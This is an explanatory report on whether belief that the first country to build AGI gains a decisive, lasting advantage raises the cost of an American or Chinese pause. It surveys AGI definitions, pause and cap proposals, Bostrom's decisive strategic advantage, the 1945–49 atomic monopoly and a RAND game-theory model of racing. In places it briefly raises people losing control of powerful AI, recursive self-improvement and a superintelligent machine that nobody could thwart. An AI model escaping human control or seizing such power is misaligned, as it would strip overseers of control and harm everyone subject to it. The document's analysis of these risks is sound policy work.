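# Belief in a decisive AGI advantage and the cost of a pause

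## What is meant by AGI, superintelligence, a pause and a cap

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are American or Chinese. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some of those companies have asked for the work to slow down or stop temporarily, chiefly because they fear that people could lose control of very powerful systems. The most common objection is that a country which slows down lets its rival get ahead. The strength of that objection depends on how much a country gains by being ahead. Many American strategists, and some Chinese ones, think the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage over every other. If they are right, a country that pauses risks letting a rival gain that advantage, which would be a far greater loss than the delay itself.

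### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, from writing software to planning a supply chain. Narrow AI may beat every human at chess but be useless for anything else. Superintelligence is AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", in the words of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to popularize the term.

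There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI has defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of many definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The same paper cites press reports that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft uses a different test, under which AGI arrives once OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a looser standard of human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks.

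Whether AGI exists can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test in *A Definition of AGI* leaves out autonomous action. A system that answers any exam question but cannot run a project unsupervised could therefore do well on that test, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition. For a strategist, the ability to run the project matters more. The well-educated-adult standard also requires parity across the whole range of abilities. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the models that researchers scored in 2024 and 2025 fell short because they were strong on knowledge but poor on basics such as storing long-term memories. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026.

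*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" names no fixed standard, because humans differ enormously and nobody has agreed which tasks count or what resources the machine may use. A rough threshold may still be good enough for policy, but the argument makes it harder to describe AGI development as a race with a finish line. Some researchers use a scale instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task humans can. CNAS allows that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". In that case, two governments racing for AGI could disagree about whether either had reached it.

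President Trump says "super intelligence" where most people say AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a November 2026 report from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, abbreviates the phrase to "SI" and explains that readers will know it as artificial intelligence. When Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he presumably means the AI that exists today.

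AGI could lead to superintelligence through AI systems that do AI research. Once they can do most of it, each generation could help build a better one, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first and think the loop could then produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. They are not neutral, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the leading developer that makes the Claude models, also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the loop "is starting to happen" across the industry. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over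 safety concerns*, the research nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

### How companies build frontier models, and what a government could restrict

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers use an automated training process to adjust the weights until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The first stage, pretraining, runs a vast body of data through the network and gives the model its general abilities. Later stages shape how it reasons and responds.

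Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four trillion trillion operations, for its R1 model. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialized chips, and sixteen of one standard type, Nvidia's H100, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips are the easiest part of AI development for a government to control because they are physical, expensive and traceable, and only a handful of firms make them and the machines that produce them. The US government already restricts China's access to the best chips, though it has licensed the sale of some.

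Better algorithms also raise capability, and they are much harder to police. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and a single invention can reduce it by more. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A government that wanted to slow this would have to restrict research itself. Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose doing so, and are somewhat reassured by their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

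A government can also step in after training, at release. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such measures keep a model from users but do not stop the company from improving it in the meantime, a distinction made in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

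A pause or a cap would be more practical in AI than in most industries because so few companies are involved. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Notable ones in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi, whose models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

### Pause, cap and pacing

Restraint is any deliberate choice to develop frontier AI more slowly than one could. Public argument tends to run its main forms together.

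A pause means stopping training above some level for a time. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, which asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but they did not. A much smaller pause did take place in November 2026, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security around its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller internal research continued, and WPXI reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's chief executive would resist calling this a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announces the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping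 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he evidently means a general halt rather than one company postponing one training run.

A cap is a fixed ceiling on compute or on capability. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could lawfully train a new model on that scale, although existing models would stay in use.

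A fixed ceiling on compute limits capability less each year as algorithms improve. If the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency continued, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would, measured at today's efficiency, match an R1-sized run after about fifteen months and a run with 27 times as much compute after three years. The proposal therefore pairs its ceiling with limits on research.

A cap on capability avoids the drift. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But an inspector can count the chips for a planned training run in advance, whereas no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until it exists. A capability cap also needs an agreed measure, and the dispute over the meaning of AGI suggests that one would be hard to find.

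Pacing means slowing progress without stopping it. Amodei has asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to help train successors, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Work would continue with older tools, but AI would improve itself more slowly. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about how advanced AI goes wrong, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the danger. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for a stop or a pause either, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government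 to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need and that they say the world lacks.

### Alone, on condition, or together

Restraint is unilateral when one side holds back regardless of what the other does. Anthropic's six-week delay was unilateral, since no competitor had promised anything in return. Conditional restraint means holding back only if the rival does, which requires a way to check whether the rival has. Mutual restraint means that both sides hold back under an agreement. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for mutual restraint in which the United States and China would lead a coalition, locate the world's AI chips and admit inspectors, because neither government would trust the other's promises.

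Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among AI industry leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Countries face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause that China didn't join. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a unilateral American pause, arguing that Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models and would also slow down.

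Whether a pause is unilateral or mutual depends on whether the parties are companies or countries. The plan in Amodei starts with Anthropic committing on its own to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments. If American companies agreed to slow down and Beijing had signed nothing, the slowdown would be mutual for OpenAI and Anthropic but unilateral for the United States.

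### What delay costs, with and without a rival

Some costs of restraint don't depend on competition between countries. The most serious is the delay of AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Amodei sells the technology and his forecast is optimistic, but delay would still matter if the benefits were more modest. If a cure comes a year late, the people who die of the disease that year miss it. These costs grow with the length of the delay, so they would be much smaller for a six-week postponement than for the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

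In principle, companies and their investors would also lose revenue. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors seemed untroubled by the latest instance, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI. But one day's trading is weak evidence, particularly since the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcement also has risks, because the powers needed to track chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, and inspections could leak secrets.

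They also list a different kind of cost, the loss of the American lead, which exists only because there is a rival. If one country slows and the other does not, the second gains power relative to the first, even if both end up richer and healthier. When Amodei explains why he opposes a pause, he mentions the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and then AI's benefits.

The medical and economic losses from a six-month delay are much the same whatever one thinks about geopolitics, but the loss of relative power varies with those views. Suppose the delay lets the rival reach AGI first. If AGI resembles electricity, a technology that every rich country ends up with, the country that came second grows more slowly for a while, buys or copies what it lacks, and recovers. If the winner can instead use its head start to cripple the other's weapons, or to pull so far ahead that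 nobody ever catches up, the loser loses its independence because of the same delay.

CNAS leans towards the milder view that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes fail. Bostrom described a much larger advantage, a "decisive strategic advantage", which would be enough for complete world domination. Some people who oppose racing to build AGI also believe in an advantage of roughly that size. Scher and colleagues, who argue for a halt, write that an aligned superintelligence might give whoever controlled it unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

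## What a decisive strategic advantage is

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" dates from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state, company or machine has one if its "technological and other advantages" are great enough for it to take control of the whole world. This requires much more than being the strongest country. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other's cities, but neither can dominate the other, because the victim would fire back. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require far more than a threat of destruction, and that the advantage needed changes over time. A weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

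The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a popular comparison for a decisive strategic advantage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book debated the same example (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). One stressed that a few hundred men had twice beaten an empire of millions. Others answered that disease also helped the Spaniards, who took rulers hostage and recruited many local rebels. Bostrom's wording allows for such factors, since it covers "other advantages" as well as technological ones, but they make the conquest weaker evidence about technology than it first appears.

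pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea, which is older than the phrase, to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described the loop now called recursive self-improvement. How far the leader gets ahead depends on how fast the loop runs. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, the first project would be far more advanced than any rival and might hold technologies that were otherwise decades away. If this took months or years, several projects could advance together, with none far ahead. pimpale expects today's language models to improve at the slower pace.

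### Singletons, and why decisive does not mean permanent

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

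A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. Countries could therefore form one by agreement, without any of them holding a decisive advantage over the rest. One reason Bostrom gives for wanting a singleton is that, if formed early, it could stop any single state from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against the others. He also sees a danger in having only one power, because a state that ruins its economy today may lose people and influence to its neighbors, or copy them and recover, while a bad singleton would have no neighbors to replace it or to learn from.

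A decisive advantage need not be permanent. Bostrom's definition requires the holder to be able to achieve domination, but it doesn't specify how long the domination must last. In his 2005 essay he says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", depending on whether surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could suppress every internal challenge. Germany's advantage over France in 1940 was decisive on the battlefield, since France fell in six weeks, yet the occupation lasted only four years. An advantage can also be permanent without being decisive. The oceans have always made the United States hard to invade, but they don't let it rule other countries.

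If a rival could dominate a country weighing a pause for ten years, that country would have a very good reason to worry about falling behind. Justifying a race despite almost any risk or harm requires the further claim that the country could never recover.

### Weaker claims that pass for it

Claims about winning at AI differ in how large the advantage is, how long it lasts, and whether the holder is willing to use it. Many of the advantages they describe would not meet Bostrom's definition.

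A commercial first-mover advantage is what a company gains by reaching a market early, such as customers who don't bother to switch and revenue to spend on the next product. It may last for decades, and companies use it without hesitation. But it falls far short of world domination, because the company must still pay taxes and obey courts, and a government that finds it too powerful can break it up.

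A side with a military edge has better weapons or information than its enemy, and therefore better odds in a fight. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and calls all three wars abject failures. That is a harsh judgment of the Iraq war, since American forces did remove the government, but defeating an army is easier than running a country afterwards. Mateusz's more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. Industrial countries could kill the islanders but have found no acceptable way to impose their will on them. Mateusz admits that these countries also have little to gain there, so the example is weak evidence of what they could do if they had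 to.

Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which urges a coalition of democracies to achieve it with AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also quote his hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left a single superpower. Amodei's phrase seems to describe something weaker than Bostrom's concept, though Mateusz treats them as the same. In 1991 the United States could win almost any conventional war, but Russia still had enough nuclear weapons to destroy it. Amodei also wants the coalition to offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support, and a coalition that completely dominated the world would not need to bargain. But Amodei goes further than Bostrom on duration, since "eternal" means the advantage would be permanent, which Bostrom says is only possible.

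Katzke and Futerman's term, "decisive military advantage", is the closest to Bostrom's. They oppose a race to superintelligence, and they use the term for what advocates of racing assume the winner would get. For the advantage to be decisive, they argue, the leap in military capability has to be very fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects or attack before it was complete. The technology also has to undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the United States might win an all-out war with China today but would not risk losing a major city to do it. The advantage would therefore not be decisive if China could still destroy a major American city after the United States built a superintelligence.

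pimpale lists several ways of defeating deterrence. An attacker could destroy every missile and submarine before launch, kill the leaders who would order retaliation, or protect its own population well enough to survive the reply. Even an attacker who managed one of these would hold something narrower than a decisive strategic advantage, because a military advantage covers the defeat of armed forces and leaves out the governing that comes afterwards.

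### Whether the holder would use it

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale would include willingness in the definition, so that an actor has such an advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to advance. pimpale's example is a germ engineered to kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to release it, but a democracy would not, and a weapon gives its owner very little power if the owner would never use it, even in retaliation.

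This is a fair point about power, but including willingness in the definition would be awkward. Governments change, and a rival cannot inspect their intentions. An arsenal could become decisive overnight because a country had elected a new president. It is simpler to ask about willingness separately.

A government's willingness to use an advantage also depends partly on how large the advantage is. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, with no deaths and no damage. A government might well flip that switch even if it would never bomb twenty cities. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum discussion, concludes that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on the holder's values.

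### The American atomic monopoly

According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on July 16, 1945, until the Soviet Union's first test on August 29, 1949. This monopoly is the obvious candidate for a decisive strategic advantage gained through technology, if any country has ever held one.

The atomic monopoly let the United States put off hard choices about military policy and stay secure with far less than its wartime effort, because it could threaten an enemy's cities with aircraft and atomic bombs, according to *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*. Geography also helped, since no enemy was close enough to invade. The bombs may also have forced Japan to surrender in August 1945, although the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week and historians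 disagree about which mattered more.

The American nuclear monopoly forced few concessions from the Soviet Union. Stalin went on installing communist governments in Eastern Europe. In 1948 his forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the Americans and British flew in food and coal for almost a year. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the aircraft, but it did not prevent the blockade.

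The United States also tried to bargain. Under its Baruch Plan of June 1946, it would have handed its atomic capability to an international agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could outvote him, and he refused. The Soviet Union offered the Gromyko Plan the same month. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists it as one of seven proposals for international control made between July 1944 and June 1946. The two governments never agreed on any of them.

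The mathematician John von Neumann favored a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported the idea at times. In his article *The Bomb and Civilization*, published twelve days after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to impose a peaceful hegemony on everyone else.

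It is hard to say whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. Dialogue Review, following Bostrom, says that in theory it could have. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group agreed, arguing that America could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would probably have provoked Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The reply is persuasive for the first year or two, when America had few bombs and its aircraft would have had to get through Soviet air defenses. The advantage may therefore have been too small to meet Bostrom's definition, at least at the start.

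American leaders were also unwilling. Several senior officers advocated preventive war, but pimpale notes that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. George Quester wrote a book, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), on why the United States did not keep the bomb to itself by threat or by war, and according to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, he examined every hypothesis. President Eisenhower, who took office after the monopoly had ended but while America was still far ahead, gave one reason against such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

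The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. It ended because the Soviet Union built a bomb, with help from spies, and the United States had not used its advantage to prevent that. American nuclear superiority lasted longer. According to pimpale, the favorable period ended in the mid-1950s, after which Soviet bombers, and later missiles, made massive retaliation more likely. Some theorists still want the United States to seek superiority to compel its nuclear rivals. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues against this view.

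### A chatbot lead and a one-year window

Suppose an American company has a chatbot that Chinese companies will need six months to match, which is close to the real gap. The company earns more money, and American workers may get more done. But China can still refuse American demands and retaliate if attacked, so the advantage is too small to be decisive. Making the lead last longer would not change this, because American companies could stay six months ahead for twenty years without ruling anyone. Most companies would willingly use such a lead, since that only means selling a better product. Six months would matter much more if AI began to improve itself so fast that a small lead grew into a huge one, but then the huge lead would be the decisive advantage.

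A state that could disable every rival's nuclear weapons for exactly one year might well have a large enough advantage, but the advantage would not last long enough to be decisive. During that year nobody could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so the state would meet Katzke and Futerman's condition about deterrence, and it might be able to dominate its rivals if its conventional forces were strong enough. But a rival that knew when its weapons would work again could promise whatever the state demanded and break the promise a year later. To keep control, the state would have to do something within the year that its rivals could not undo, such as destroying their weapons factories or occupying their capitals.

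That would take a very willing government, probably one prepared to act without warning. pimpale separates weapons that work as public threats, as nuclear weapons do, from those that work only while secret. A method of disabling missiles probably belongs to the second group, because a rival that heard about it would look for a fix. The state could not safely announce what it had and wait for concessions. If its leaders hesitated, as American leaders did for four years, the rival would recover its weapons and the advantage would be gone.

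## How the belief changes the cost of holding back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organization, model the fear of reaching AGI second. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army, and they assume it would be a sudden break from earlier AI.

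### Two countries, two speeds

In the RAND model, two countries each choose how fast to develop AI. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. A country can race, which means going faster and spending less effort on reducing risk, or it can hold back, which is much milder than a pause and means an ordinary pace with ordinary precautions.

In the model, AGI is certain to arrive, and one of two countries builds it first. That country receives A, which covers everything it gains from building and using AGI before its rival. The other receives B, the value of adopting AGI once it exists. The first-mover gap is A − B. If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

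If either country races, both also lose c, the expected harm from hurried development, such as losing control of an AI system, helping somebody build a biological weapon, or starting a war between great powers. The table gives a country's expected payoff in each of the four possible outcomes, first as a formula and then with invented numbers for two values of B. In both cases x = 0.3, A = 100 and c = 10.

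| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | B = 60 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 80 | 50 |
| Race | Hold back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 78 | 60 |
| Hold back | Race | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 62 | 20 |
| Race | Race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 70 | 40 |

Suppose the rival holds back. Racing then raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). That product is the first-mover term. Racing also costs c, so it pays only if

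(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival races, a country that holds back lowers its chance of coming first from 0.5 to x, so it loses the same first-mover term. It saves nothing, because the rival's decision to race already imposes c on both countries. Racing is therefore always the better reply to a rival that races.

If the first-mover term is larger than c, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race, and each ends up worse off by c than if neither had, because each still has an even chance of coming first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet.

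If c is larger than the first-mover term, the countries are in a coordination game. Each prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The outcomes where both hold back and where both race are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice, but both countries prefer the one where they hold back.

### What happens if second place is worth nothing

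With B = 60, the first-mover gap is 40 and the first-mover term is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the shared risk of 10. A country that breaks away from mutual restraint gets 78 instead of 80, so restraint is stable.

Now suppose the country's leaders read Bostrom and decide that whoever comes second will lose everything. They set B to 0 and keep every other number the same. The first-mover term rises to 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice the shared risk, so racing dominates even if the chips, the laboratories and the dangers of the technology have not changed. The loss from holding back while a rival races also rises, from 8 to 20.

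RAND's model requires B to be positive, so zero is a limiting case. This matters little because the result depends on the gap between A and B, not on either number alone. Payoffs of 150 and 50 would lead to the same choices as 100 and 0. With these odds, racing dominates whenever the shared risk is less than a fifth of the gap. If A stays at 100, racing becomes dominant when B falls below 50.

The belief's effect is bounded because x cannot fall below zero, so the first-mover term cannot exceed half the gap. If the shared risk is more than half the gap, mutual restraint is stable even if racing would make victory nearly certain.

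The loss from a pause also depends on how long the pause is. Suppose a short one lowers a country's chance of coming first only from 0.5 to 0.48. If the rival races, the country's expected payoff falls by 0.8 when B is 60 and by 2 when B is 0. The belief still makes the loss two and a half times as large, but the loss is small in both cases. A six-week delay by one company, such as Anthropic's, would probably change a country's odds by even less, unless AI were already improving itself so fast that a few weeks could decide the race.

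### How much trust a country needs

Mutual restraint can be stable and still be hard to reach, because a country has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival holds back. The expected value of holding back exceeds that of racing by qc minus the first-mover term, so holding back is better only if q is greater than the first-mover term divided by c.

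When B is 60, that fraction is 8/10, and a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. When B is 90, the first-mover term is 2 and 20% confidence is enough. When B is 0, the fraction is 2 and no amount of confidence is enough. Belief in a large prize therefore raises the confidence a country needs to justify holding back, well before it makes holding back irrational at any level of confidence.

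This is why Abraham and colleagues think that a shared fear of catastrophe would not produce cooperation by itself. The United States and China would also need ways to share information and verify each other's promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they concede that it may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race. They don't think any rival is, and they argue that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, which lowers the rival's q in the terms used here.

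### Why punishment may come too late

Real governments can watch each other and change their pace in response, which often makes cooperation easier. If two countries expect to deal with each other indefinitely, each can threaten to race forever if the other cheats, and a country that cares enough about the future will not cheat. The threat fails if both know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both cheat then. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both cheat from the start.

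AGI creates a related problem because its arrival ends the game, so a cheater who gets there first is never punished. Nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues therefore build a second version of their model in which the countries choose again in every round. AGI arrives during a round with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, both countries collect the benefits of ordinary AI progress, which the paper calls interim returns, and go on to the next round.

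Suppose the interim returns are the same whatever the countries choose. Both start by holding back, and both will race permanently if either one cheats. A cheater improves its odds only if AGI arrives in the same round, because after that the rival races too and the odds return to even. The cheater pays c in either case, because at least one country will be racing when AGI arrives. Cheating does not pay if

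c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

This condition is the same as the earlier one, except that the first-mover term is multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives within the round. In the example with B = 0, where racing dominated, mutual restraint can now hold if that chance is less than one half.

The model does not specify how long a round lasts. The most useful reading is the time a country needs to detect cheating and respond, since a cheater can pull ahead for that long. The next table keeps B at 0 and assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives. It shows the right-hand side of the condition, which is a country's expected gain from cheating before subtracting c.

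| Average wait for AGI | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 months | 3.1 | 12.6 |

If the shared risk is 10, restraint fails only when AGI is about six months away and a response takes just as long. If the risk is 2, restraint also fails when AGI is two years away and a response takes six months, or when AGI is six months away and a response takes one month. For a given risk, the outcome depends on how long a response takes relative to the wait for AGI. An agreement that works when AGI is ten years away may therefore fail when it is one year away, even though nobody's values have changed, unless inspectors become much faster. Whether a government could hide a large training run for that long is a separate, practical question.

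The model keeps p the same whatever the countries do, so racing improves a country's odds of being first without bringing AGI any closer. In reality, a pause should delay AGI and give inspectors more time, though secret work would bring AGI closer and reduce that time.

The assumption of equal interim returns is also generous to restraint. Abraham and colleagues show that cooperation is easy to sustain over a long wait if holding back brings higher interim returns than racing. Holding back may bring higher returns if hurried products cause accidents, but racing could instead bring both countries faster growth and better medicine in the meantime. Those benefits would accumulate each round, so a long wait would make cooperation harder to sustain.

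Long waits can also delay agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. States that expect to live with a deal for a long time have more reason to honor it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do. Countries that expected AGI within a year might therefore bargain faster, but they would find the deal harder to enforce.

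### Relative gains

International relations scholars debated a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Liberal institutionalists thought that states could cooperate even without a world government, because each would accept a deal that made it better off. Realists doubted this. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist position, arguing that states worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others, because a partner may later become an enemy. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would bring it "large absolute gains" if its partner would gain even more, according to a passage quoted by Lieshout (1992) in *Neo-institutional realism*.

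Grieco expressed this as a formula. A state values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state minds the difference. If the state gets more than its partner, the difference adds to the outcome's value. Lieshout tests the formula on a deal that gives a state 25 and its partner 60. With k = 0.7, the state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. He objects that this contradicts Grieco's claim that states refuse deals from which their partners gain more.

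Grieco's formula can be added to the RAND model. The winner values being ahead by A − B and the loser dislikes being behind by the same amount, so the gap between winning and losing grows from A − B to (1 + 2k)(A − B). The shared risk stays the same because both countries bear it. In the example with B = 60, the first-mover term exceeds the shared risk of 10 once k is greater than 0.125, so even a slight dislike of being behind is enough to produce a race. If B were 90, k would have to be greater than 2. A concern with relative gains is therefore most likely to cause a race when the absolute stakes already come close to justifying one.

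A country that expects the winner to dominate it has a low B even if it doesn't care about rank, because losing its independence is a loss in absolute terms. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, recast the debate along these lines. Earlier writers had mostly explained the disagreement by assuming that states want different things. Powell used a simple game in which a state worries about its rival's gains when the rival could turn them against it by force. Whether the states can cooperate depends on the cost of fighting. According to a summary of the general argument on E-IR, a website on international relations, cooperation has poor prospects when that cost is low and becomes feasible when it is high enough.

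Nuclear weapons make war between great powers ruinous, so the United States can tolerate some Chinese gains in wealth and technology. An AI that could disarm the other side would be a decisive strategic advantage, because its owner could go to war without ruinous losses. Every gain that brought a rival closer to such an AI would then be dangerous. Without an advantage of that kind, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the winner could not dominate the other countries and they might catch up.

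Coming second could be bad for a country even if it were never conquered. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, gives the example of a dispute between India and China, in which accepting the status quo left China with what it held and India with less than it wanted. When two countries divide a fixed good, one side's gain is the other's loss, even if goodwill follows. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models states that arm partly because arms influence how they settle such disputes. A country with AGI might win a series of disputes over territory or trade without fighting. B would then fall between the two values in the example, and whether racing was the dominant strategy would depend on how many of those disputes mattered.

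Relative gains can also matter less than Grieco thought if states share a large enough danger. Lieshout observes that a state facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an ally that stands to gain far more than it does, because destruction would be worse. In the RAND model, the shared risk takes the place of the common enemy.

### When teams choose how careful to be

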